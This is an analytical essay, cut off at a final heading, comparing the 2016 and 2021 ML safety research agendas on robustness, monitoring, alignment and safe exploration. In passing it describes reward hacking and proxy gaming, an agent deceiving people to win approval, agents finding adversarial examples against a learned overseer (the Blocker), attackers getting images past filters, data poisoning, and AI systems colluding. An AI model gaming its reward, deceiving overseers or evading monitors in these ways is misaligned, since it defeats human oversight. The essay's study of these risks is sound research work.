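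None of these reports gives an error rate or a comparison with human drivers. They do show that "Black Swan" covers both rare events that developers can foresee and events outside all prior experience, which nobody can list. Encounters with stopped school buses, for example, are a small part of all driving, but every developer knows they will happen.

### Why systems need to be unusually robust

Small error rates add up when a system is in wide use. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". If p is the probability of success, then

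number of nines = −log₁₀(1 − p)

If 1,000 cars each pass 20 stop signs a day, a success rate of 99.9% (three nines) means 20 mistakes a day, and 99.9999% (six nines) means one mistake every 50 days.

Rare events can also be common in total when there are many kinds of them. The agenda quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan: "Things that have never happened before happen all the time." A system exposed to 300 independent kinds of once-in-a-century event will meet about three of them in an average year. Preparing for ten of these kinds would cover only a thirtieth of the expected events.

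Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that matching human robustness would not be enough. They cite the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, which groups of people had great difficulty handling. They expect future systems to work in larger and more connected environments with more feedback loops, and therefore to face more extreme events than today's systems do. The two crises support the claim that human performance is not always good enough, but they don't show that a model could do better. A model that learns from records of human decisions may also learn the same mistakes.

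Developers have some incentive to make systems robust, because customers notice frequent failures. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this incentive is much weaker for events outside prior experience. A company and its competitors could all put off preparing for such events for years without visible consequences.

### Stress tests, simulated shocks and adaptation

The main research proposal is harder tests. Hendrycks and colleagues want researchers to test systems until they fail, and to prefer "wild" distributional shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, to "mild" ones. They also want some tests to be difficult even for people. Such tests are hard to score because test designers usually get the correct answers from people. Simulations partly avoid this problem, since designers can judge a decision by its consequences.

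A simulation can also include things that a fixed collection of pictures cannot, such as a sudden shock that permanently changes how the environment develops. If a bridge collapse alters traffic for the rest of the simulation, the agent cannot wait for normal conditions to return. Different runs should have different kinds of shock, because an agent that has practised only with bridge collapses may not cope with a flood.

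The other is feedback, where a system's outputs change its later inputs. Suppose that a 1% fall in a share price makes trading programs sell, which pushes the price down by a further fraction r of that fall, and that each further fall has the same effect. The total fall is

1% × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1% / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the price falls by 2%. If r is 0.9, it falls by 10%, and if r reaches 1, the formula sets no limit on the fall. A developer who tested one of these programs on recorded prices would miss the danger, because recorded prices don't respond to the program's sales.

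Tests should cover agents as well as classifiers so that they can reveal competent errors. For example, an assistant that books a flight to the wrong city but completes every step of the booking correctly would pass a test that checks only whether the payment went through.

To improve performance on such tests, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest unusual sources of training data, including simulated inputs that could never occur naturally. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a Black Swan, because an event is no longer outside the system's experience once a researcher has put it into a benchmark or a training set. A good score may only show that the developers prepared for that event. Researchers have to hope that practice with many strange events also helps with others that nobody has thought of. The agenda offers no direct evidence for this, although researchers could test it by keeping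 whole types of event out of training.

Since nobody can anticipate everything, Hendrycks and colleagues also want models to keep adapting after release. A driving system might adjust to a new style of road sign after seeing a few of them. But a system that keeps learning can learn the wrong things, especially if someone deliberately feeds it bad examples. The agenda cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post offensive messages. Adaptation may therefore make a system better at handling rare events but also easier to attack.

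### Adversarial robustness

The agenda's second Robustness problem shifts the focus "from unpredictable accidents to carefully crafted and deceptive threats". Typical targets are neural networks that detect intruders or malware. Most research had studied attackers who are allowed to make only tiny changes to an input. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that simplified problems like this help progress but warn against relying too much on any single one.

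*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* recommends studying attacks that people can see, as Gilmer and colleagues also recommended in 2018. It also recommends studying attacks that the defenders don't know in advance. To test a defence against unknown attacks, the testers have to keep some types of attack secret until the defence is finished. Even then, the test covers only attacks that the testers thought of, and a real attacker may think of others.

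Other proposals assume a weaker attacker. Many attacks in the literature assume full access to the network, but users of an online service can usually only submit inputs and see the outputs. Hendrycks and colleagues think it may be possible in practice to defend an unreleased model against someone who can query it only a few times, or not at all before the real attempt.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose an attacker submits variations of a forbidden picture, and each has the same small, independent chance of getting past a filter. His chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the chance for each variation and n is the number of tries:

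| Chance for each variation | Success within 1,000 tries | Success within 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% | 9.6% |
| 0.5% | 99.3% | 4.9% |

Halving the filter's weakness makes almost no difference if the attacker has 1,000 tries, but with ten tries it nearly halves the attacker's chance of success, so the risk formula works again. Real attackers can do better because they can use each output to choose the next variation and open several accounts to get around a limit on tries.

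Defenders also have advantages that most studies ignored. A self-driving car has several cameras, and an altered image that fools one may not match what the others see. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using such inconsistencies to "box in adversaries". This should work well against someone who tampers with a single camera's signal, but less well against a sticker on a stop sign, which all the cameras see.

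Most defences were also static, so attackers could take as long as they liked to find a weakness and still be able to exploit it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose defences that change while in use. These would be harder to study in advance, but attackers could try to steer the changes, as users of the chatbot Tay did.

Certification, the most rigorous of the proposals, means proving that no permitted change can alter the model's answer. The proof is short for a simple model, such as the weighted sum of 10,000 pixels that scored a room's tidiness, where changes of at most 0.02 per pixel can move the score by no more than 2. If a similar model answers "stop sign" when the score is above zero, a picture that scores 2.5 is safe from every permitted change, but one that scores 1.5 could be pushed below zero. In a deep network, the largest possible change in the score is usually too hard to calculate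 exactly, so researchers prove an upper limit instead. If that limit is too far above the true maximum, they cannot certify some pictures that are safe.

A certificate does not depend on the skill of whoever tests the defence, so it would have prevented the failures of 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a series of published defences with better attack programs. But it holds only for the changes it was computed for. The picture that scores 2.5 has no guarantee if someone rotates it by ten degrees, because rotation can change many pixels by more than 0.02.

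### The proposal to unify the two problems

At the end of the Robustness section, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the problems of withstanding rare events and withstanding attacks might become one. A system built for the worst environment an adversary could choose might also cope better with bad environments that arise by chance.

Part of this is certain. An average can never be higher than the maximum. If a model's error rate is at most m when an adversary picks the worst condition from some set, it is also at most m when chance picks the condition from that set. For conditions outside the set there is no such limit, and the model could fail every time. If a share q of all situations lies outside, then

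average error rate ≤ (1 − q) × m + q

With m at 5% and q at 1%, the limit is just under 6%, which looks reassuring. But tail events matter because of the harm they do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an error inside the set costs 1 unit and an error outside it costs 1,000. The expected cost per situation could then be as high as

0.99 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = about 10.05

A perfect defence inside the set would lower this only to 10. Worst-case protection over a defined set covers random events inside the set but guarantees nothing about events outside it, where the danger from Black Swans lies.

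A defence may also help against perturbations outside the set it was designed for, but this isn't guaranteed. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against small-norm perturbations also made a classifier's predictions more stable under ordinary disturbances. Those disturbances were mild, however, and Gilmer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another defended classifier to 0% by changing only the background of images of handwritten digits.

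Enlarging the set to include rare events is difficult because the small-norm method depends on the correct answer staying the same. A stop sign with slightly altered pixels still means stop, but one that an officer holds upside down does not, so a model trained to give the same answer for every version of the sign would be wrong in the second case. Researchers would have to describe every such case and specify the right response, which nobody can do completely.

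In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues note that preparing for Black Swans could also make a system harder to attack, because future attackers might create novel events or strike during a crisis. This protection has limits, since an attacker can keep exploiting a single rare failure.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" treats the two problems as still separate. A table in the same appendix shows which hazards each problem directly helps with. In it, adversarial robustness does not directly help with long-tail events, and Black Swan robustness does not directly help with adversaries. The paper describes the table as a snapshot of the present and says only that unification "may" be possible.

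"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also suggests that a model could flag unusual adversarial inputs or respond to them with low confidence, although an attacker would then try to fool the detector too.

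## What the 2021 agenda added, merged, moved and dropped

Hendrycks and colleagues say little about how their list relates to the one from 2016. They write that some of their themes extend the earlier ones, "such as Robustness and some portions of Alignment", and that they also identify new problems. In an appendix they remark that over the years "some previously proposed problems have been discarded", but they do not name any. Comparing the two texts item by item gives the following map:

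| 2016 agenda | Place in the 2021 agenda | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift: performing well | Robustness, under Black Swans and tail risks | Merged |
| Distributional shift: knowing when performance is bad | Monitoring, under anomaly detection and calibration | Moved |
| Distributional shift: covariate shift, partially specified models, risk estimation, contracts | None | Dropped |
| Safe exploration | Part of a sentence in Alignment, under unintended consequences | Dropped as a heading |
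| Negative side effects | Alignment, under unintended consequences | Renamed and widened |
| Reward hacking, including learned rewards that an agent can fool | Alignment, under proxy gaming | Renamed and tied to adversarial robustness |
| Scalable oversight | A few lines in Alignment, under proxy gaming | Dropped as a heading |
| Security (a related problem) | Robustness, under adversarial robustness, and Monitoring, under backdoors | Promoted |
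| Abuse (a related problem) | Monitoring, under malicious use, and Systemic Safety, under cybersecurity | Promoted |
| None | Robustness, under competent errors | Added |
| Privacy, fairness and policy (related problems) | Still outside the agenda | Unchanged |

### Attackers, extreme events and competent errors

In 2016, security and abuse were each a single question in a list of related problems. Attackers appear in all four categories of the 2021 agenda. Robustness covers people who try to fool a model. Monitoring covers people who misuse a model or plant a backdoor during training, for instance by uploading a few poisoned pictures to a website from which developers collect data. In the Alignment section, Hendrycks and colleagues write that both optimisers and adversaries can game an objective. Systemic Safety includes defence against hackers who take control of a model through faults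 in the software around it.

Hendrycks and colleagues name AI policy, privacy, fairness and ethics as related areas that they support but leave out of the 2021 agenda. The corresponding 2016 list included security, which the 2021 list omits, presumably because security is now part of the agenda.

The 2016 agenda already discusses rare disasters under safe exploration, where an agent might cause one by trying an unfamiliar action. In the 2021 agenda, they are mostly events that happen to a system, such as a market crash or an odd road sign. The remedy also changes, from making agents choose actions more carefully to making systems cope with unexpected events.

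Competent errors have no clear predecessor in the 2016 agenda, which attributes failures under distributional shift to false beliefs, as when an agent wrongly concludes that a region lacks electricity. In the CoinRun experiments of 2021, an agent that skilfully runs past a coin to the end of the level may see the coin and still pursue the wrong goal. Hendrycks and colleagues place competent errors under Robustness, but they return to the problem under Alignment, where they warn that a system may not pursue its written objective. In both places they cite the same 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

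### Ordinary shift inside a problem about rare events

The 2016 problem compares two distributions, p0 for training and p\* for use. The 2021 problem concerns events that are rare and very harmful. A robot that moves from an office to a factory experiences a shift, although factories are common. The reverse can also happen. Suppose that one sign in a million is of a particular odd type, both where a company collects its training pictures and where its cars drive. Nothing has shifted, so the importance weight p\*(x)/p0(x) is 1. But the probability that a training set of one million signs contains no sign of this type is

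(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

and if the type does appear, it will usually do so only once or twice. A method that looks for differences between the two distributions would find nothing wrong. This is a good reason to study rare events as such. But Hendrycks and colleagues did not add a problem about rare events alongside the one about shift. They have a single problem for both, and its title and nearly all its examples concern the rare events.

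The 2021 agenda prioritises "wild" shifts over "mild" ones, terms from Mandelbrot and Hudson's 2004 book on financial markets. This still leaves room for ordinary shifts, because wildness is judged by how much the model's accuracy drops, not by how strange the event seems to people. A new hospital is ordinary, for example, but could count as a wild shift for the tumour classifier in WILDS.

This rule gives less attention to smaller drops in accuracy, even though they can cause more errors in total. Suppose a mild shift affects 99% of a model's inputs and lowers accuracy on them by 2 points, while a wild shift affects the other 1% and lowers accuracy by 50 points. The mild shift adds 1.98 errors per 100 inputs and the wild shift adds 0.5. The 2021 preference makes sense if an error in the wild cases does at least four times as much harm as one in the mild cases, which is plausible for a self-driving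 car but much less plausible for a speech recogniser that has trouble with accents.

### Knowing when a model is wrong

The second half of the 2016 goal was that a model should detect when it performs badly. The 2021 agenda moved this goal to Monitoring, where the information is mainly for the people who operate the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare future machine learning systems with nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The organisations that run these are called high reliability organisations because they have been relatively successful at avoiding catastrophes. They need early warnings, which an anomaly detector could supply. The detector must catch most hazards, but if it raises many false alarms, its operators will stop paying attention, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

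This is difficult because real hazards are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 inputs are dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are real. If it flagged 0.1% of the harmless inputs instead, nearly half of its alarms would be real.

Anomaly detectors in 2021 were far from this standard. Detectors for large images could not reliably recognise previously unseen random noise as anomalous. Hendrycks and colleagues think the central difficulty is how models represent their inputs, because the features that a network learns from familiar data may not distinguish unfamiliar data. They also want detectors to help explain where an anomaly came from and to separate harmless anomalies from dangerous ones. They list detecting "distribution shifts or changes to the environment" among the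 newer uses that need study, so part of the 2016 problem reappears here under nearly the same name.

In the 2021 agenda, the detector is also meant to catch misuse, a purpose it did not have in the 2016 section on distributional shift. People who misuse a model have a reason to try new methods, since familiar ones are easier to spot and block. When the detector finds something, it can trigger a fail-safe policy and flag the case for a person. Amodei and colleagues had proposed the same two responses to unfamiliar inputs, acting cautiously or asking for help.

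Calibration, by contrast, helps an operator judge how far to trust an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues want models to assess their domain of competence, the set of inputs they can handle. Operators who cannot judge a model's competence may defer to it too often and give up too much control.

They also suggest that models could express uncertainty in words, with conditions attached. Their example is a forecast that event A has a 60% chance if B occurs and a 25% chance if it does not. If an operator thinks B has a 40% chance, the overall chance of A is

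0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% = 39%

If a model gave her only the 39%, she could not update the forecast when B happened. It is harder to attach calibrated confidence to whole sentences and paragraphs, which have no fixed list of possible answers.

The move to Monitoring changes who has to act. In the 2016 agenda, the model itself should detect that it is performing badly and, ideally, respond. In the 2021 agenda, the detector can be a separate program, and a person may decide what to do. A separate detector can guard a model that someone else trained. But a person may not have time to respond, as Amodei and colleagues had pointed out, and safety then depends on the fail-safe.

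The two categories overlap. A diagram at the start of the 2021 Robustness section lists "Detect unforeseen attacks" among the tasks for robustness research, so detecting attacks stayed partly in Robustness.

### The missing statistical methods

Much of the 2016 section on distributional shift covers methods that start from an explicit assumption about how new data relate to old. The 2021 agenda has no successor to the main ones, and it does not mention covariate shift, partially specified models, unsupervised risk estimation or contracts. Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose harder benchmarks, unusual training data and models that adapt after release. They give each problem only a few paragraphs, however, so a missing method is weaker evidence of a change of mind than a missing problem would be.

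The 2021 agenda kept some of the 2016 agenda's goals without the methods. Unsupervised risk estimation, for example, was supposed to estimate a model's error rate without labels. Calibration can also provide this estimate. If a model is calibrated on data from a factory and its average confidence there is 70%, it is wrong about 30% of the time. But risk estimation was meant to derive the error rate from a stated assumption, such as three independent views of each input. Calibration offers no such derivation, and Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that it gets worse as data shift.

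Contracts resemble the certificates that the 2021 agenda recommends against attacks, since both are guarantees with an explicit condition. But a certificate's condition limits the size of a change to one input, and a move to a new building changes every input by far more than any such limit. In their introduction, Hendrycks and colleagues complain that machine learning systems "exhibit neither modularity nor encapsulation", so engineers cannot divide them into parts and use each part without knowing its internals. Contracts were meant to help with this problem, and the 2021 agenda offers no replacement for them.

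### Proxy gaming and adversarial robustness

The 2021 agenda renamed reward hacking "proxy gaming" and connected it much more strongly with attacks. Amodei and colleagues listed resistance to adversarial examples as one of ten possible remedies for reward hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues called progress in robustness and monitoring "key to mitigating proxy gaming".

Like the 2016 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues reason that an agent seeking a high score finds the errors in a learned reward network, much as an attacker would. They conclude that learned reward functions themselves need adversarial robustness and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes.

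A learned reward can be accurate on average and still lead an agent to choose a bad plan. Suppose the reward wrongly gives its top score to one plan in 10,000. An agent that compares ten random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares 50,000 has over a 99% chance. A stronger optimiser therefore needs a more accurate reward.

In his comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks wrote that adversarial robustness "is needed for proxy gaming". He described reliability in rare events as a simpler problem on the way to adversarial robustness, because an optimiser can exploit any remaining weakness. On this view, work on the two Robustness problems also prepares for a problem in Alignment, although the agenda lists them separately. Hendrycks and colleagues kept this arrangement in a May 2023 summary, which includes more robust reward models among the tasks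 for Alignment.

But not every defence against attackers will work against an agent in training. A limit on queries may stop a person trying to fool an online filter, but an agent may need millions of reward scores to learn. A guarantee that covers only tiny changes to an input helps little if the agent can choose any plan. And some reward hacking involves no error by a network. When the cleaning robot closes its eyes, a network that counts visible messes correctly reports none.

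The agenda relies more on Monitoring for such cases. Its main example is an agent that earns its reward through human approval and could earn more by deceiving people. An anomaly detector might detect unexpected behaviour and help decide when to stop the agent. Other systems might check statements that people cannot verify in a reasonable time. This suggestion is the clearest remnant of scalable oversight, the 2016 problem about objectives that take too many resources to check often. Scalable oversight, like safe exploration, has no heading of its own in the 2021 agenda.

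Hendrycks and colleagues keep the problem of negative side effects under "unintended consequences". They recommend agents that avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear, and they cite several papers on side effects. They also widen the problem to include harms that build up across a society, as when platforms that maximised clicks unintentionally addicted many of their users.

### What remains of safe exploration

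In the 2021 agenda, the phrase "safe exploration" appears only in the bibliography, in the title of the Safety Gym paper. The advice that remains in the text is to avoid unintended consequences by teaching systems to abide by constraints, "be less brazen, and act cautiously".

This advice does not mention learning. A trained agent can obey a constraint that it broke many times during training. The gridworld agents, for example, fell into the water before they learned a safe route. Both papers that Hendrycks and colleagues cite for constraints are about damage during learning, so the 2016 problem is still covered in the references.

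In the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues explain why they prefer constraints to penalties. A designer cannot predict which penalty will produce the level of safety she wants. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that produces a safe agent by the end of training does not ensure that the agent behaves safely during training.

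Ray and colleagues also answer the objection that constraints only move the alignment problem, because a designer can specify a constraint as badly as a reward. They reply that an agent could learn constraints from human data, just as it can learn rewards. Constraints may also transfer better between tasks. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. This somewhat supports the 2021 decision to put constraints under Alignment.

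The same part of the agenda recommends agents that prefer actions they can easily reverse. Ray and colleagues reject reversibility as a definition of safety because that definition rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. The two positions are compatible, since an agent can prefer reversible actions and still take an irreversible one when it is clearly worthwhile. But the agenda does not explain how strong the preference should be.

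In the other paper, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether human intervention could let an agent learn without a single catastrophe. In three Atari games, they defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. A person watched the agent for 4.5 hours and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. The researchers then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

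Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still amounts to 100 deaths per million frames.

Saunders and colleagues also tried large penalties without blocking, but those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, an agent that had avoided the danger for a while forgot what it had learned about it and had to cause another catastrophe to relearn it. This supports the case against relying on penalties alone.

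The failure in Road Runner connects all three problems in this comparison. The Blocker had learned from a beginner's actions, but the agent proposed different ones as it improved, which is a distributional shift. The agent also found adversarial examples, situations in which the Blocker wrongly allowed a catastrophic action. Safe exploration therefore depended on the Blocker's robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument for learned rewards but not for exploration.

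The method also took a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimated that some other Atari games would require years of it, and the games had to run slowly enough for a person to step in.

Other approaches to safe exploration have counterparts elsewhere in the 2021 agenda. The fail-safe triggered by an anomaly detector resembles the trusted controller in the 2016 agenda, and flagging a case for a person resembles human oversight. But none of the twelve problems is about getting an agent to learn without doing damage, and none of the proposed tests measures accidents during learning. Hendrycks and colleagues advise that models keep adapting after release, when a bad experiment has real consequences, but the danger they mention there is poisoned data.

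By 2023 the remaining advice had even less to do with exploration. In their summary, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the task as teaching systems to follow rules and constraints "specified in natural language", which fits a language model better than a robot that learns by trial and error.

Research on safe exploration continued regardless. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes methods that enforce constraints during learning and calls their extension to several interacting agents an "emerging frontier". In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives much of the supervisor's work to a second agent, though a person still stands by to take over. The second agent decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to return control. Unlike the original Blocker, it learns together with the robot, so it can adapt as the robot's behaviour changes.

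### The cleaning robot in a factory

The overview of the 2016 agenda has the cleaning robot learn in an office and then go to work in a factory. Each of the following mishaps could happen there:

| Mishap | 2016 agenda | 2021 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| The robot uses a method that was fine for offices and damages the floor | Distributional shift | Robustness |
| It is as confident as it was in the office, so nobody steps in | Distributional shift | Monitoring (calibration) |
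| Nothing alerts the operator that the building is unlike any in the training data | Distributional shift | Monitoring (anomaly detection) |
| It tries a wet mop on a running machine to see what happens | Safe exploration | No heading; advice on constraints in Alignment |
| It pushes over a stack of parts that was in its way | Negative side effects | Alignment (unintended consequences) |
| Someone sticks a pattern on the floor that makes it ignore a spill | Security, a related problem | Robustness (adversarial robustness) |

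The first three mishaps may be a single event, and the 2016 agenda treated them as one problem. Splitting them is practical because accuracy, calibration and anomaly detection need different measurements, and a group can make progress on one without solving the others. A good anomaly detector is useful even if nobody can make the robot clean factories well. The split also makes weaknesses harder to hide, because a model that is accurate but overconfident will do badly on a separate calibration test.

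The cost is that progress on the separate tasks may not add up. Suppose the robot cleans 1,000 patches of factory floor and gets 400 wrong. A Monitoring group builds a detector that flags 300 of these errors. A Robustness group, working separately, halves the number of errors. The result depends on which errors it removes:

| Robot | Correct | Wrong and flagged | Wrong and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
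| Original, no detector | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Original, with detector | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Improved, with detector, if the improvement removes errors of both types equally | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| Improved, with detector, if it removes only errors that the detector would have flagged | 800 | 100 | 100 |

In the last row, both groups can report success, but the robot makes as many unnoticed errors as before the improvement. This is plausible because obvious errors are often the easiest to find and fix. Amodei and colleagues had specifically warned against silent errors, and their two-part goal would have drawn attention to the last column.

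Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that their four areas are "interconnected and interdependent", even though they separate related work into different categories, and that safety requires research on all of them. A system with a good objective may still pursue the wrong goal after a Black Swan event or be compromised by an attack. Anomaly detection can help expose proxy gaming, spot suspicious network activity and trigger fail-safes. In their appendix, it is the only one of the twelve problems listed as directly reducing all five hazards, which range from long-tail events to adversaries.

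The 2021 agenda illustrates the point with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each layer of protection has holes but the next layer may cover them. This is a convincing case for working on all four areas. But extra layers don't help where the holes line up, as they do in the last row of the table. Finding such overlaps requires testing the robot and its detector together and counting the errors that get past both. The agenda recommends separate benchmarks for robustness and detection, and comes closest to a joint test when it suggests detecting unusual adversarial inputs or giving them low confidence.

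## What the changes show about research priorities

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for going beyond the 2016 list. Recent progress in machine learning had created new problems, such as unexpected abilities in very large pretrained models, which learn from a huge, general dataset before being adapted to a task. They also wanted to cover risks that come from the setting in which people use a model. Neither reason explains why the 2021 agenda added a heading for attackers and dropped the one for safe exploration.

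A selection rule in the introduction to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* may explain more of the change. The paper focuses on cases where more capable models are likely to be less safe, or where a problem will otherwise get harder within the decade. By this rule, a distribution shift that larger networks handle better matters less than an attack that works on networks of any size. But the paper does not apply the rule to the 2016 problems one by one. Ordinary distribution shift might also have passed it, since Hendrycks and Dietterich had found in 2019 that robustness to corruption barely improved as networks became more accurate.

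### The 2021 priority ratings

In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their twelve problems one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The dots have these meanings:

- **Importance.** One dot means that progress reduces the risk of catastrophes. Three mean that it directly reduces the risk of the "more plausible permanent catastrophes".
- **Neglectedness.** One dot means that the problem is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Three mean that few papers on it appear there.
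- **Tractability.** One dot means that even a large research effort would probably achieve little at present. Three mean that it would achieve a lot, starting with some easy gains.

The totals in the last column are simple sums, which the appendix does not give:

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
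| Representative outputs (calibration and honesty) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Hidden model functionality | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Value learning | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Translating values to action | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Black Swans and tail risks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Value clarification | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Informed decision making | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
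| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Adversarial robustness has the lowest total rating. Adding the ratings is a crude measure, because a second dot may not be worth as much as a third, but multiplying them also puts adversarial robustness last and the same two problems first.

Both Robustness problems have two dots for importance, while all three Monitoring problems have three. The 2016 goal of knowing when a model is wrong moved to Monitoring, so by these ratings it became more important than the problem it was originally part of.

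In the 2021 agenda, what remains of safe exploration is the advice on constraints, which falls under "unintended consequences". Hendrycks and colleagues gave that problem three dots for neglectedness, although Amodei and colleagues had called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. Hendrycks and colleagues were probably not thinking of the safe exploration literature when they chose that rating.

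### Why a promoted problem can rate low

A heading in the agenda means that a problem belongs to machine learning safety. The ratings answer a different question, which is where one more researcher could do the most good. Suppose that n researchers reduce risk by 10√n units if they work on a well-known problem and by 4√n units if they work on an obscure one:

| | Well-known problem | Obscure problem |
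|---|---|---|
| Researchers at first | 400 | 4 |
| Total benefit | 200 | 8 |
| Benefit of one more researcher | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Researchers after 100 of them switch | 300 | 104 |
| Benefit of one more researcher | 0.29 | 0.20 |

At first, a newcomer does almost four times as much good on the obscure problem, although the well-known one accounts for nearly all the benefit so far. After 100 people have switched, the next newcomer should choose the well-known problem. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that if everyone follows the ratings, neglected problems "will suddenly become overcrowded".

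A rating for a whole problem also doesn't show differences within it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that robustness to unforeseen attacks was fairly neglected, though adversarial robustness in general was not.

The ratings soon changed. In a post that Hendrycks co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, some of the problems have new boundaries and new scores:

| Problem | 2021 (importance, neglectedness, tractability) | 2022 |
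|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 2, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Calibration | 3, 2, 2, in a joint rating with honesty | 2, 1, 2 |
| Honesty | 3, 2, 2, in a joint rating with calibration | 3, 3, 2 |

Calibration looked fairly neglected in 2021 because it shared a rating with honesty, which had received little research. Calibration alone scored lower than adversarial robustness. Rare events no longer had a separate entry under Robustness. Small differences between the 2021 totals are therefore weak evidence of firm priorities.

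### Reasons for and against robustness work

The 2022 post gave adversarial robustness more importance, arguing that safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) needs very high reliability. The main danger it describes is an AI system that exploits errors in another system's model of human values, which the 2021 agenda raised under proxy gaming. Systems that watch for destructive behaviour also need protection from such exploitation.

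Researchers who do not care about image classifiers still have a reason to study attacks on images. These attacks can follow the model's gradient and are very strong, while attacks on text models were weaker at the time, so images offered a better preview of defence against a powerful optimiser. Hendrycks added that almost none of the defences for image models improved general abilities, so this work was unlikely to speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

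The post also lists criticisms, without necessarily endorsing them. Two are the familiar complaints that research concentrated on small changes to images and that defences reduce accuracy. A third is that little of what researchers learned about images had carried over to text. This weakens the argument for images as a preview, because success on images is then little help with a system that plans in words. Another criticism is that two intelligent systems might collude, in which case making one resistant to the other would not help. That is more speculative, since it assumes that any two intelligent systems would cooperate whatever their goals.

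### From reinforcement learning to pretrained models

One explanation for the new agenda is that research had moved from agents that learn by trial and error to large pretrained models. This fits the authors' own account, and it would explain why safe exploration was dropped, since a model that learns from a fixed collection of text does not explore. The 2022 post supports this explanation indirectly. According to the post, research on AI systems that avoid seeking power may be hard because it depends on sequential decision making, which safe exploration also depends on and which the post calls less developed than other areas of machine learning.

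The shift toward language models does not explain why the 2021 agenda puts more emphasis on attackers, since its examples in the section on attacks are malware detectors, copyright filters and cars, not language models. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also predicts that future systems will be "more agent-like", which is a reason to keep safe exploration on the agenda.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers collected up to November 2023 and sorted them by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, including corrupted images and wrong labels. Unsafe exploration appeared in more papers than adversarial attacks. Ordinary robustness was therefore a bigger subject in this sample than the 2021 agenda's emphasis on extreme events would suggest.

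Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's category of unsafe exploration, however, is broader than the 2016 problem because it includes bad behaviour caused by a badly specified reward, which Amodei and colleagues treated separately. Their selection also favoured papers framed as safety research, because they searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and excluded papers with no clear safety motive. Papers on safe exploration easily meet these criteria, but papers that treat attacks purely as a security problem may not. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also followed citations from eleven influential papers, including the 2016 agenda.

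The same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, later expanded the collection to 1,780 safety papers from before July 2025. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they report that unsafe exploration and distributional shift were still widely studied. One of them assigned the categories from titles and abstracts alone, so the boundaries are again rough. Even so, both reviews are good evidence that the field did not abandon safe exploration when the 2021 agenda dropped its heading.

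### From accidents to malice and catastrophe

A second explanation is that the meaning of safety had widened to include hazards other than design errors, such as attackers. The 2016 agenda covered only accidents, while the 2021 agenda lists "Adversaries & Deception" among five types of hazard and measures importance by the risk of permanent catastrophe.

The ratings don't fully support this explanation. If malice had become the main concern, adversarial robustness should have scored three dots for importance, but it scored two. In another appendix table, which lists the risks each problem directly reduces, Black Swan robustness is marked for risks to individual systems, the organisations that operate them and future systems, while adversarial robustness is not marked for organisations.

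The importance rating for adversarial robustness rose in the 2022 post, which addressed readers who already worried about human extinction. Its reasons were mostly about AI systems that exploit one another's errors, not about criminals, so concern about catastrophe explains more of the later rating than concern about malicious people does. It is unclear whether the authors had changed their minds or could say more to a different audience.

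The agenda's scope widened between 2016 and 2021, but the authors' concerns may have changed much less. Two of the 2016 authors also helped write the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

### Crowded topics

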